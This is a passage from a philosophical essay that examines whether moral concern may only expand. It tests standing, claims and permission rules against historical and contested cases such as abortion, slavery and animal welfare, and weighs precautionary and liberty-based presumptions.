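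People who have made real sacrifices for strangers are more informative. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 176 similar people who hadn't. The donors had wider moral circles and were no less concerned about their families and friends. But 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can for anyone anywhere, showed less concern for family and friends than the comparison group. They are committed to impartiality as a principle, so this may reflect their beliefs about favouring one's family rather than a lack of concern.

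None of these studies added a new group to people's moral circles and then measured what happened to the others. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets came closer to an experiment on the budget in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025). In five studies with 4,776 people, they told some participants that empathy is a limited resource and others that it is unlimited. The first message often made people less empathetic, but the second generally didn't make them more so. The lack of an increase was disappointing because Hasson and colleagues had reported in *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* (2022) that people who believed empathy was unlimited felt more of it towards other groups, and rarely less towards their own.

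People's concern for others may have a fixed limit partly because they believe it does. A real limit would matter, since a tired nurse may have little sympathy left for her last patient. But people can give full moral weight to someone's interests without feeling sympathy, as a judge can with a defendant she can't stand.

### Protecting only standing

Under the standing rule, every being that counted yesterday must still count today. Adding a being to those that count doesn't remove any other, so the rule is consistent. The Welsh parent and the toddler both have standing before and after the smacking ban. A society could also recognise that a fetus has standing without withdrawing standing from the pregnant woman. A society can therefore follow this expand-only rule, contrary to the argument's conclusion that nobody can follow one.

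The rule protects very little, because it doesn't stop a being's moral weight from falling almost to zero. Swiss legislators could have agreed that a lobster's pain matters, given it a thousandth of the weight of a cook's inconvenience, and let cooks go on boiling lobsters alive. Ruiz points to this gap when he separates the width of the moral circle from its depth, since the rule protects only the width.

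Most people have much more moral concern for some members of their moral circle than for others. In four studies in China, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* found a stable ranking, with family and close friends at the top, then fellow citizens and respected figures, then foreigners and stigmatised groups, and murderers outside the circle. The gap between the centre and the fringe was smaller among people who identified strongly with all humanity. The smaller gap could mean more concern for the fringe or less for the centre, and the standing rule does not distinguish between the two.

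*Deconstructing the Moral Circle* found that people attribute rights against harm to more beings than they feel obliged to help, and that only this sense of obligation reliably predicted whether they intended to help. A society could therefore follow the standing rule while its members did almost nothing for most of the beings it covers.

The standing rule would not have ruled out factory farming. *The moral circle is not a circle* argues that factory farming, despite the harm it did, probably didn't shrink the West's moral circle, because farmed animals were already well outside it. If so, the rule didn't apply to them. Even if they were just inside, farmers could still have caged hens as long as everyone agreed that the hens' suffering counted for something.

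Ruiz thinks the weight given to someone's interests can even be negative. People have sometimes regarded destroying enemy soldiers, or a plague of insects, as good in itself. Someone who thinks this way treats an enemy's pain as a reason to cause more of it. In a perverse sense, the enemy's interests then do give others reasons, so a careful supporter of the rule would have to specify reasons to *protect* him.

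She might go further and say that nobody's weight may fall, but a person could still lose out under that rule, because weights affect decisions only through their ratios. If a society leaves Ann's weight at 1 and raises everyone else's from 1 to 10, it will treat her exactly as if it had left theirs at 1 and cut hers to 0.1.

Protecting her weight *relative* to other people's would be worse. Ruiz describes progress for women as mostly a gain in weight. When women's interests came to count for as much as men's, each man's weight fell relative to each woman's, and a rule that protected relative weights would have forbidden that change. A rule that protected shares would forbid any expansion, since Cara's arrival lowers everyone else's share.

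Another repair is to require that nobody's interests count for less than anyone else's similar interests. This would protect both Ann and the women. But it is just Singer's principle of equal consideration, which does not involve expanding or contracting. A society that already followed it would not need a rule about the direction of change.

### Protecting claims, and the order in which they arrive

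Many people who want a one-way ratchet probably have claims in mind. They don't want a future government to decide that some group may be beaten or enslaved after all, even if the group kept its standing.

The claims rule can't protect every individual claim, or Ben could never repay the ten pounds he owes Ann, because repaying her would end her claim. It has to protect general kinds of claim, such as a lender's claim to repayment. Even then it has the awful result that a Parliament following it could not have freed enslaved people, because the law before abolition recognised a slaveholder's claim to their labour.

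A supporter can reply that the rule covers only genuine moral claims, and that nobody ever had a genuine claim to own another person. That is true, but people would have to agree on which claims are genuine before applying the rule, as with moralized liberty.

The claims rule also favours older claims over newer ones that contradict them, even when both seem reasonable. Suppose a country recognises a pregnant woman's claim that the state not prevent her from having an abortion. Later, many of its citizens become convinced that a fetus has a claim that the state protect its life by preventing abortions. The state can't fulfil both duties. The rule forbids the country to withdraw the woman's claim, so the country must refuse to recognise the fetus's.

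Now suppose the country recognises the fetus's claim first. When its citizens later become convinced that the woman has a claim to decide, they must refuse to recognise it. The two versions of the country may have heard the same arguments and found them equally persuasive. They end up with opposite laws only because they heard the arguments in a different order.

The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. Irish voters added the right to life of the unborn to their constitution in 1983, and about two-thirds of those who voted in 2018 chose to remove it. If both countries had adopted the claims rule in 1990, neither could have made its later change. Abortion would still be a constitutional right in the United States and almost always a crime in Ireland. Whatever one thinks about abortion, the rule would have preserved a mistake in one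 of these countries.

With one conflict of this kind, a society can end up with either of two moral codes. With ten independent conflicts, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible codes, and a society could reach any of them without breaking the rule.

These conflicts arise between claims rather than between beings with standing. As Thomson argued, someone can accept that a fetus is a person and still deny that it has a claim to the woman's body. So a society that follows only the standing rule reaches the same result whether it recognises the woman or the fetus first.

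A supporter of the claims rule can avoid the contradiction by treating each claim as a pro tanto reason, which others can outweigh. The state would have one reason to leave the woman free to decide and another to stop her, and it would act on the stronger. The order in which it recognised the claims would no longer matter, because recognising one reason doesn't exclude the other. But the rule would become nearly as weak as the standing rule. Ireland could have kept recognising the fetus's claim after 2018 while giving it so little weight that it never prevailed.

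The rule's results also depend on how people describe a claim, and a lawyer could probably choose whichever description suited her client. The smacking ban ended a Welsh father's claim that the police not arrest him for smacking his child, so the rule seems to forbid the ban. But if he only ever had a claim that the police not arrest him while he obeyed the law, he still has it, and the rule allows the ban.

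### Protecting permissions as well

The argument from liberty comes closest to succeeding against a rule that protects both claims and permissions, because it can be proved that a new claim cancels a permission. In the household where Ann, Ben and Cara each receive letters, there are six questions of the form "May Ben open Ann's letters?" Each answer either gives the owner of the letters a claim or gives the other person permission to open them.

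A rule that protects permissions stops the household from changing a permission into a claim, and a rule that protects claims stops the reverse change. If the household adopts both rules, it must keep for ever the six answers it happened to have that day. For example, if England had adopted both rules in 1800, bull-baiting would still be legal there.

Even this rule doesn't contradict itself, because a society can obey it by making no changes. But the rule no longer allows concern to expand in the way its supporters wanted. It also treats permission to hurt someone as no less worthy of protection than a claim not to be hurt, which hardly anyone believes. People who support the expanding circle usually want to protect potential victims rather than other people's freedom to harm them.

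The freeze isn't quite complete, because some traditional duties are owed to nobody in particular. Kant, for example, thought people have a duty not to be cruel to animals but denied that they owe it to the animals. If a society that agreed with him came to believe that a horse has its own claim not to be whipped for fun, it would add a claim without cancelling a permission, because whipping the horse for fun was already forbidden. A society could also drop a duty owed to nobody, which would add a permission without withdrawing a claim.

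The rule would leave more room for change if it protected only explicit permissions. Most newly condemned harms are acts that nobody ever formally allowed, so a society could still ban them. But Wales could never have removed the defence of reasonable punishment, and a believer could never set aside the permission to eat meat that God gave Noah.

A rule that fixes so much of today's morality makes sense only if today's morality is very nearly right. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell give a reason to doubt that it is in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think people are so fallible about what morality requires that we should be wary of any account of progress whose content is settled in advance. An expand-only rule adopted in England in 1800 would have protected the opinions of people who were confident that husbands should control their wives' property.

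### Progress by dropping prohibitions

The changes discussed so far have mostly been new prohibitions, but some of the clearest moral progress of the past century consisted of dropping old ones. Buchanan and Powell list ten types of moral progress and call this one *proper demoralization*. Their examples include no longer condemning same-sex relations, interracial marriage, premarital sex and lending money at interest. Its counterpart is *proper moralization*, as when people came to condemn duelling, foot-binding and sexual harassment at work.

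Other philosophers also treat the removal of prohibitions as important. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that moral opinion has moved over the centuries towards liberalism, by which he meant moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous coercion. He counts both freeing slaves and ceasing to jail gay men as part of this trend. Sauer's typology has separate categories for gains in liberty and autonomy, "fewer bad norms", "more good norms", the expanding circle and the contracting circle. He thinks the expanding circle is often only a welcome by-product of more basic moral improvements.

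The standing rule would not have blocked any of these repeals, since nobody loses standing when two men may legally live together. The claims rule is harder to apply, because we have to ask whether the old prohibition protected anybody's claim.

Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. If the duty to abstain was owed to nobody, Parliament could lift it without withdrawing a claim. But the English judge Patrick Devlin argued in 1959 that a shared morality holds a society together, and that society has a right to use the law to preserve it. If Devlin was right, society had a claim that men abstain, and the claims rule would have required Parliament to keep the ban.

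Richard and Mildred Loving married in Washington, DC, in 1958 and went home to live in Virginia, which still banned marriage between white and non-white people. A judge gave them a suspended prison sentence on condition that they leave the state for 25 years. Virginia's highest court had defended the ban as preserving "the racial integrity of its citizens", which makes racial integrity sound like something the Lovings owed their white neighbours. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1967. The claims rule would have blocked that decision if it counted the neighbours' supposed claim.

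The ban on lending at interest clearly gave borrowers a claim. Medieval church lawyers held that a lender who charged interest wronged the borrower and had to pay the interest back. When Christians came to accept interest, borrowers lost that claim, so the claims rule would have blocked the change. The claims-and-permissions rule would have blocked it too, since it protects everything the claims rule protects.

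Someone could object that legalising homosexuality expanded the circle, because the interests of gay people came to count for more. This is plausible, but it damages the argument from liberty, because here wider concern made millions of people freer. A supporter of the argument could still reply that the police lost their permission to arrest men for having sex in private. But that restricts what officials may do to people, and it would be strange to call it the liberty that Parliament sacrificed.

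Ruiz sees a problem with stretching the circle to cover such cases. If expanding the circle means only giving standing to new beings, it leaves out many kinds of moral progress, including the removal of bad prohibitions. If it means every kind of improvement, it is just another name for moral progress and doesn't explain what the improvements have in common. Supporters of an expand-only rule face a similar choice. If they read "expansion" broadly enough to include every good change, their rule only tells societies to improve and never get worse. Nobody would dispute that, but it is too general to help anyone decide what to do.

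### Beings that dropped out of the circle

Some changes remove a being from the circle. Gwern thinks accounts of the expanding circle overlook the gods, who used to be among its most important members. In one story from Herodotus, Pan complains to an Athenian messenger that the city has neglected him. The messenger reports this to the authorities, who listen respectfully and remedy the neglect.

The dead have also lost a great deal. The rich bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 and provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely to pray for his soul. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a Fellow of the college, as writing that only one chaplain and two prayers a year remained. Gwern adds that Europeans later dug up thousands of Egyptian mummies and ground some into paint.

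If Pan once had standing, the standing rule would forbid the Greeks to stop counting him, but they could give him so little weight that they never sacrificed another goat to him. The claims rule would require them to continue the sacrifices, and it would require New College to resume praying for its founder every day. Two prayers a year may be enough to satisfy the standing rule.

One could respond that Pan never existed, so nobody withdrew anything from him. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point about witches. Lewis thought people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which he considered an advance in knowledge rather than in morality. He compared it to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house.

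This response changes the rule to protect the standing that beings *really* have, rather than the standing a society has given them. The Greeks could then forget Pan without breaking the rule, because he never really had standing. But anyone who wants to exclude a group can say the same of its members, and no one could prove them wrong from the rule alone.

In other cases the thing exists but may have no interests. Buchanan and Powell argue that it can be progress to stop giving moral standing to sacred objects, rivers and mountains, at least when doing so does unacceptable harm to beings that do deserve concern. If villagers let a child die of thirst because drawing water would offend the river, they should change their minds about whether the river counts. The standing rule would let them give the river so little weight that they could draw the water, but it would not let them decide that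 the river doesn't count.

Gwern's examples also include prisoners, whose losses many people would want a rule to prevent. American prisons hold tens of thousands of people in solitary confinement, and plea bargains have largely replaced trials by jury. Nobody has declared that prisoners lack standing, so the standing rule doesn't cover their treatment. A claims rule would have kept Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, but it could also have protected an accused person's claim to a real chance of a jury trial.

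The table applies each rule to claims, permissions and standing as law or custom recognised them at the time.

| Change | Standing rule | Claims rule | Claims-and-permissions rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales bans smacking | Allows it | Allows it, if the father's claim against arrest covered only lawful acts | Blocks it |
| Britain abolishes colonial slavery | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| England and Wales legalise sex between men | Allows it | Blocks it, if society had a claim | Blocks it, if society had a claim |
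| The US Supreme Court ends bans on interracial marriage | Allows it | Blocks it, if white citizens had a claim | Blocks it, if white citizens had a claim |
| Christians accept lending at interest | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Germany abolishes noble privileges | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| The Greeks stop believing in Pan | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The German nobles, whom Sauer counts as a case of the circle rightly contracting, lost privileges but still mattered morally as much as anyone else. Pan is the only one in the table who loses standing. A supporter of the standing rule could handle his case by adding an exception that lets a society remove a being from the circle once it discovers that the being doesn't exist or has no interests.

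The exception would also cover rivers, but it would bring back the dispute about the fetus. Someone who believes an early fetus has no interests would say that a society that once gave it standing may now correct the error, as the Greeks did with Pan. Her opponent would say that the society is excluding somebody real, as slaveholders did. Both could accept the rule and its exception and still disagree about whether an early fetus has interests.

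## Reasons for treating expansion and contraction differently

Someone who gives up on finding a workable expand-only rule may still accept *the asymmetry*, the view that extending moral concern needs less justification than withdrawing it. She can agree that parents, hunters and slaughterers have lost permissions, and that some of those permissions were worth having. She only has to show why a proposal to start protecting a group should face an easier test than a proposal to stop protecting one.

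The asymmetry could be strong or weak. A *strict rule* would forbid a society from withdrawing concern for any reason. A *presumption* would forbid it unless the reasons were especially strong, just as a jury must acquit unless the prosecution proves its case. Plain *weighing* would favor neither side, and the society would act on whichever reasons were stronger.

### Harm and the liberty to inflict it

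Mill's *harm principle*, from *On Liberty*, is that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. This limits what society may forbid, but it doesn't require society to forbid anything. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a more positive claim from it, writing that hardly anyone would deny that preventing harm to others is always a reason for a prohibition. He added that it isn't always a conclusive reason, since preventing a minor harm may not justify the burden on society.

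A supporter of the asymmetry can build on this as follows.

1. Preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a prohibition.
2. A serious harm usually costs its victim more than anyone else loses by giving up the permission to inflict it.
3. Extending moral concern usually protects somebody from a serious harm, and withdrawing it usually exposes somebody to one.
4. So extending concern is usually easier to justify than withdrawing it.

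Feinberg offered a way to defend the second premise even when both sides appeal to liberty. He compared options by their *fecundity*, the number of further options each one opens up. A kidnapper who locks a woman in a cellar stops her from going to work, seeing her friends or doing almost anything else she had planned, whereas he could still do nearly everything else if he had to leave her alone. Feinberg allowed for exceptions, such as a man who takes a stranger's car in an emergency and leaves the owner stranded. He also thought some laws, such as curfews, close far more options than they open, so they need a justification other than liberty.

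Critics can object that people will call almost anything a harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that the harm principle would permit religious persecution if Catholics could say that Protestant worship harmed them. Mill answered that such harms are too speculative to count. A supporter of the asymmetry can add that her second premise is about serious harms, such as pain, injury and death, not a Catholic's distress at hearing a Protestant hymn.

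This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on how serious a harm is, and a prohibition can cause serious harm too. Bans on cruelty to animals seldom do. A fox-hunting ban deprives the rider of a day's sport, whereas the hunt kills the fox, often after a frightening chase. The case for banning slaughter without stunning is less clear, because some believers lose much more than a pastime. Even with foxes, the argument works only if the ban reduces harm, which Lord Brown doubted.

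A ban on abortion subjects women to pain and physical risk, and it may also take away more of their freedom than Mill's followers can easily describe. In *Authority and Coercion*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein says that on Mill's view the only freedom at stake is the freedom to end a pregnancy without interference. Ripstein prefers Kant's idea of freedom as independence, which includes deciding what purposes one's own body will serve. A woman whom the law compels to stay pregnant loses that freedom for months because her body serves someone else's purposes, while a hunter who is forbidden to hunt still controls his own body.

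But if a fetus counts as fully as an adult does, its death is as serious as any other harm. So the argument favours protection in most disputes about animals, but it can't settle the abortion dispute until people agree on how much a fetus has to lose. The argument supports weighing each case separately, because each step compares particular harms with particular losses, though the results will usually favour the victim.

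### The cost of leaving someone out

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) uses the story of Kate Bainbridge to warn against assuming that someone feels nothing. At 26, Bainbridge developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors assumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained to her why she had a feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she described how painful and frightening it had been to have fluid sucked out through her mouth. Birch also describes how, before the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies without even light anaesthesia.

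Birch thinks that wrongly assuming a being can't feel is usually worse than taking precautions for one that can't. The first mistake tends to lead to terrible harm, while the second wastes time and money, which is usually less serious and easier to control. If Birch is right, a society that is unsure whether a being can feel should lean towards including it.

How strongly we should favor expansion over contraction depends on how we handle uncertainty about which beings are sentient. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Sebo compares three principles. An *incautionary* principle lets people treat a being as non-sentient when they are unsure. A *precautionary* principle requires them to treat it as sentient. An *expected value* principle requires them to multiply the chance that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

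The same principles can also apply to moral standing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an animal has standing, and that a practice does it 100 units of harm if it does. A ban would prevent all the harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the expected value principle supports the ban if the loss of liberty is 5 units, but not if it is 20.

| Principle | Harm that counts | Ban that costs 5 | Ban that costs 20 |
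|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| Expected value | 10 | Adopt | Reject |
| Precautionary | 100 | Adopt | Adopt |

Sebo finds the incautionary principle the least plausible of the three. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo, 2024), he argues that a being should get some consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering. This low threshold may still require little of people, because in the example a one in a thousand chance gives an expected harm of only 0.1, which most losses of liberty would outweigh.

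The expected value principle can favour contraction as well as expansion. Suppose the society bans the practice, which imposes a burden of 5, and new research then lowers the chance of standing from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. The expected harm is now 3, so by the same reasoning the society should lift the ban. To justify a presumption, a supporter of the asymmetry needs a more cautious principle. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of sacrificing 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500. The expected loss is only 5, so expected value can't justify that much caution. The bioethicist Tomasz Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between such attitudes to risk, because they lead to different policies.

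Wrongly including a being may also do great harm. Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a review of Birch's book, warns that people's freedoms will shrink needlessly if society is too quick to decide that something can suffer. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how great the harm could be. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had a millionth of a human being's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they would have as much capacity as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the world's population. Someone who added up their interests this way might have to demolish London to save the insects that die there every year, which would be a terrible mistake if insects feel nothing.

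Birch replies that precautions must be proportionate. He rejects "hair-trigger" principles, which would ban an activity at the first sign of risk, and proposes four tests. A precaution must be permissible in principle, reduce the risk enough, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with other policies. He thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling crabs alive without stunning them first, and this ban would still let people eat crab. He would ban octopus farming altogether, because he doubts anyone could do it humanely.

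Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to make these decisions and revisit them when the evidence changes. The panels may break with precedent if they can justify it, and so may withdraw a protection. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything then depends on what the panels consider proportionate, and that human panels will probably protect human interests. That seems likely, but it also makes Birch's proposal much less dangerous to liberty than his critics' arithmetic suggests. He defends something closer to a presumption that a possibly sentient being deserves consideration, followed by weighing its interests against others.

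Birch applies the same approach to human fetuses. He calls them *sentience candidates* from the start of the second trimester, meaning that their sentience is by then a realistic enough possibility that ignoring it would be irresponsible. He proposes that doctors consider pain relief during fetal surgery and in some abortions. But he denies that abortion becomes wrong when the fetus becomes sentient, because he thinks its ethics depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy. Pain relief, like stunning a crab, is a precaution that imposes little burden, whereas compelling a woman to stay pregnant imposes a very heavy one on her.

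An opponent of abortion could apply the calculation to the fetus's death instead of its pain. But if Thomson is right, the opponent needs to estimate both the chance that the fetus has standing, here 10 per cent, and the chance that a fetus with standing has a claim to the woman's body. If the second chance is 30 per cent, and the harm counts decisively only when the fetus has such a claim, the relevant chance falls to 3 per cent and the expected harm to 3. The opponent can answer that losing a whole life is much worse than 100 units of harm. At 2,000 units, even a 3 per cent chance gives an expected harm of 60. Since nobody knows the right numbers, the result mostly depends on the views each side started with. Żuradzki seems right that the priority on avoiding wrongful exclusion needs a separate justification in each area.

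Research on fetal pain also shows why a society should be able to change its mind. In the 1990s the pain researcher Stuart Derbyshire called the term "fetal pain" a misnomer. In 2010 he was part of a working group of British obstetricians and gynaecologists that concluded a fetus can't feel pain before 24 weeks. In 2020 he and a colleague, John Bockmann, suggested that a fetus might be sentient from 12 weeks. If a country tied its legal limit for abortion to such estimates and adopted a strict expand-only rule, each estimate that put sentience earlier in pregnancy would lower the limit. The country could never raise the limit again, even if scientists found that the estimate was wrong.

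### Judges with an interest in the case

Mill gave another reason to distrust old exclusions in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He offered to let established custom count against him unless he could show that "my judge has been tampered with". He argued that nobody had ever compared male rule with other ways of organising society and found it best. Men first dominated women through physical strength, he said, and the law then turned this fact into a right. He thought that people who hold such power come to identify with it, so the arrangement's long survival is no evidence that it is good.

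People tend to judge their own conduct leniently. Those who wrote the laws on slavery, marriage and farming often benefited from giving little weight to slaves, wives and animals, who had no vote and could seldom object effectively. So a society should be more suspicious of its reasons for leaving a group out than of its reasons for including one. In the earlier example, suppose legislators who eat shrimp put the chance that shrimp have standing at 10 per cent. If they have reason to think that self-interest has halved their estimate, they should use 20 per cent. This doubles the expected harm to 20, which exceeds the ban's burden of 15 and makes the ban worthwhile.

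But powerful people have benefited from prohibitions too. From 1857 until 1923, an English husband could divorce his wife for adultery alone, while a wife had to prove that her husband had also done something else, such as deserting her. Men who condemned women's sexual freedom gained control over their wives by doing so, and could claim to be protecting the family. Someone suspicious only of exclusions would have accepted that claim as genuine moral concern. Mill was writing against restrictions, such as the laws that kept women out of public life.

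A better version of the argument depends on who loses a permission when morality changes. Self-interest is unlikely to explain why legislators give up a permission they use themselves, but much more likely to explain why they take one only from other people. This supports a presumption in favour of self-restraint, whether or not that restraint expands moral concern. However, showing that legislators acted from self-interest doesn't show that the change was wrong. To use Mill's image of the judge, if someone has bribed a judge, we should ignore the verdict, but we still don't know whether the defendant is guilty.

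For animals, the argument is strongest against practices that most people share. Mill observed that the law had permitted slavery until less than forty years before he wrote, though only a small fraction of the English profited from it. Most voters eat meat, and animals cannot vote. Vera-Espinoza and Esquivel-Marín (2026), in *Why do we need to prove that pigs feel?*, expect that Birch's citizens' panels would share the usual human bias against other species. Designing a panel without this bias is hard. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that if there is a 10 per cent chance that insects have a millionth of human sentience, a proportional panel would need about a hundred representatives of insects for each representative of humans. The argument gives much less support to the Belgian bans on slaughter without stunning, since most of those who voted for them gave up nothing.

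People on both sides of the abortion dispute have a personal interest in the outcome. A fetus can't object, and people who don't want a child may find it convenient to believe that it doesn't count. Every voter has already been born, so none risks anything by permitting abortion. But men have written most abortion laws, and they will never have to carry an unwanted pregnancy. The suspicion of self-interest applies to both positions, so it can't create a presumption for either.

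### Mistakes that nobody can undo

According to one argument, people who are unsure whether to forbid an act should prefer the mistake they can correct. A society can lift a mistaken prohibition the next year, but it can't bring back someone whose killing it wrongly permitted.

Suppose a town wants to drain a lake to build houses, which would kill all the lake's snails. There is a 10 per cent chance that the snails have moral standing, and if they do, killing them is a harm of 100. Leaving the lake alone for ever would be a harm of 20 to the town. Draining it has an expected harm of 10, so if the town must decide today, it should drain the lake.

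Suppose a two-year study could settle whether snails count, and the town would lose 4 by waiting for it. If they do count, the town will leave the lake alone and lose another 20. If they don't, it will drain the lake and lose nothing more. The expected loss from waiting is 4 + (0.1 × 20) = 6, which is less than 10. So a temporary ban is the best choice, even though a permanent one would be worse than no ban.

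The example supports a presumption in favour of protection while people are still learning, but not a strict expand-only rule, because waiting is worthwhile only if the town can lift the ban afterwards. If every protection were permanent, the town would have to choose between losing 20 and an expected loss of 10, so it would drain the lake at once. A rule meant to protect more beings could therefore make legislators reluctant to protect any whose standing was uncertain.

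A supporter of the strict rule could exempt temporary protections from it. Ruiz thinks societies may need provisional protections for invertebrates and other beings whose moral status is still uncertain. Birch similarly suggests that a time-limited ban might be appropriate for some neural organoids, which are lab-grown clusters of human brain tissue. This exemption is sensible, but a society could then call almost any new protection provisional, and the rule would hardly constrain it.

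Lifting a ban also doesn't always restore what people lost under it. If South Korea legalised dog farming again, a farmer who had demolished his kennels wouldn't get them back. A hunt that has disbanded its pack may need years to breed and train another. These losses are usually less final than death, but no one should count the finality of death twice. If the 100 units already include the permanence of the snail's death, the only further reason to wait is that the town may learn something.

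A pregnancy doesn't last long enough to wait for a two-year study. An abortion can't be undone, but if the law prevents one, neither can the months of pregnancy, the birth or any injury the woman suffers, and she will have a child for the rest of her life. Restoring the permission a year later may help other women, but not her. Since both choices are irreversible, irreversibility can't settle which is right. An opponent of abortion can fairly say that death is worse than an unwanted pregnancy, but she is then comparing how serious the harms are, rather than whether they can be undone.

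### When two presumptions meet

Together, these arguments make a presumption for protection reasonable in many cases, especially when a being may suffer badly and people would give up little to prevent it. But the presumption of liberty, which Bentham accepted and Mill relied on in *The Subjection of Women*, reverses the asymmetry. A society that follows it should find it harder to add a prohibition than to drop one.

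Sometimes the two presumptions don't conflict. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg appealed to a general presumption against coercion when he asked whether private sex between consenting adults should be a crime. Nobody in that case needs protection from harm, so someone who also holds the presumption for protection can agree with him.

Mill's campaign for women was an unusually easy case for someone who favours both liberty and impartiality, because giving women the same legal position as men would make women freer and treat everyone more equally. He said that his opponents faced a "double presumption", because they opposed freedom and recommended partiality. With animals, the two aims conflict. A person who wants to ban fox-hunting asks for more impartiality between humans and foxes, but she also wants to restrict what humans may do.

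Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong treat both presumptions as forms of caution and see no reason why either should always take priority. Mill is cautious about restricting people without enough evidence of harm, and Birch is cautious about hurting a being that might be sentient.

A version of the earlier example, again with an expected harm of 10, shows where the presumptions disagree. Suppose someone who presumes in favour of protection adopts a ban unless the loss of liberty is more than 1.5 times the expected harm, while someone who presumes in favour of liberty rejects a ban unless the expected harm is at least 1.5 times the loss of liberty.

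| Cost of the ban in liberty | Plain weighing | Presumption for protection | Presumption for liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 8 | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| 12 | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| 20 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

It makes no difference which presumption a person holds when the cost is 5 or 20, but when it is 8 or 12, someone who holds both has to both adopt and reject the ban. If she thinks the presumptions are equally strong, she can let them cancel out and go back to plain weighing. Otherwise she has to decide which is stronger on some basis other than the presumptions themselves.

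Someone who accepts both a presumption for liberty and a presumption for protection could apply the first to the law, since it is mainly about coercion, and the second to her own conduct. A cook who thinks lobsters might feel pain can stun them without waiting for proof, while still asking Parliament for better evidence before it punishes cooks who don't. Birch instead sets a low bar for taking a being's possible suffering seriously, then requires people to show that a particular precaution is proportionate.

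The presumption for liberty gives no guidance when both sides have liberty at stake, as a kidnapper and his victim do. Ripstein thinks people miss this when they picture laws as restrictions on a lone individual. But a law requiring cooks to stun lobsters before cooking them gives the lobsters no freedom, so in that case the presumption clearly favours the cook.

For the same reason, it favours the pregnant woman, at least early in pregnancy. Someone who holds both presumptions might think abortion is usually wrong, because the fetus may count morally, and still oppose a law against it, because the state needs a stronger case before it takes control of a woman's body. Many people hold a view like this, and it is consistent. But an opponent of abortion who is nearly certain that the fetus is a person won't accept it, since few people would leave the killing of a newborn to the mother's conscience.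 Judging an act wrong without outlawing it is easier to accept when the act harms lobsters, because most people are much less sure that a lobster counts.
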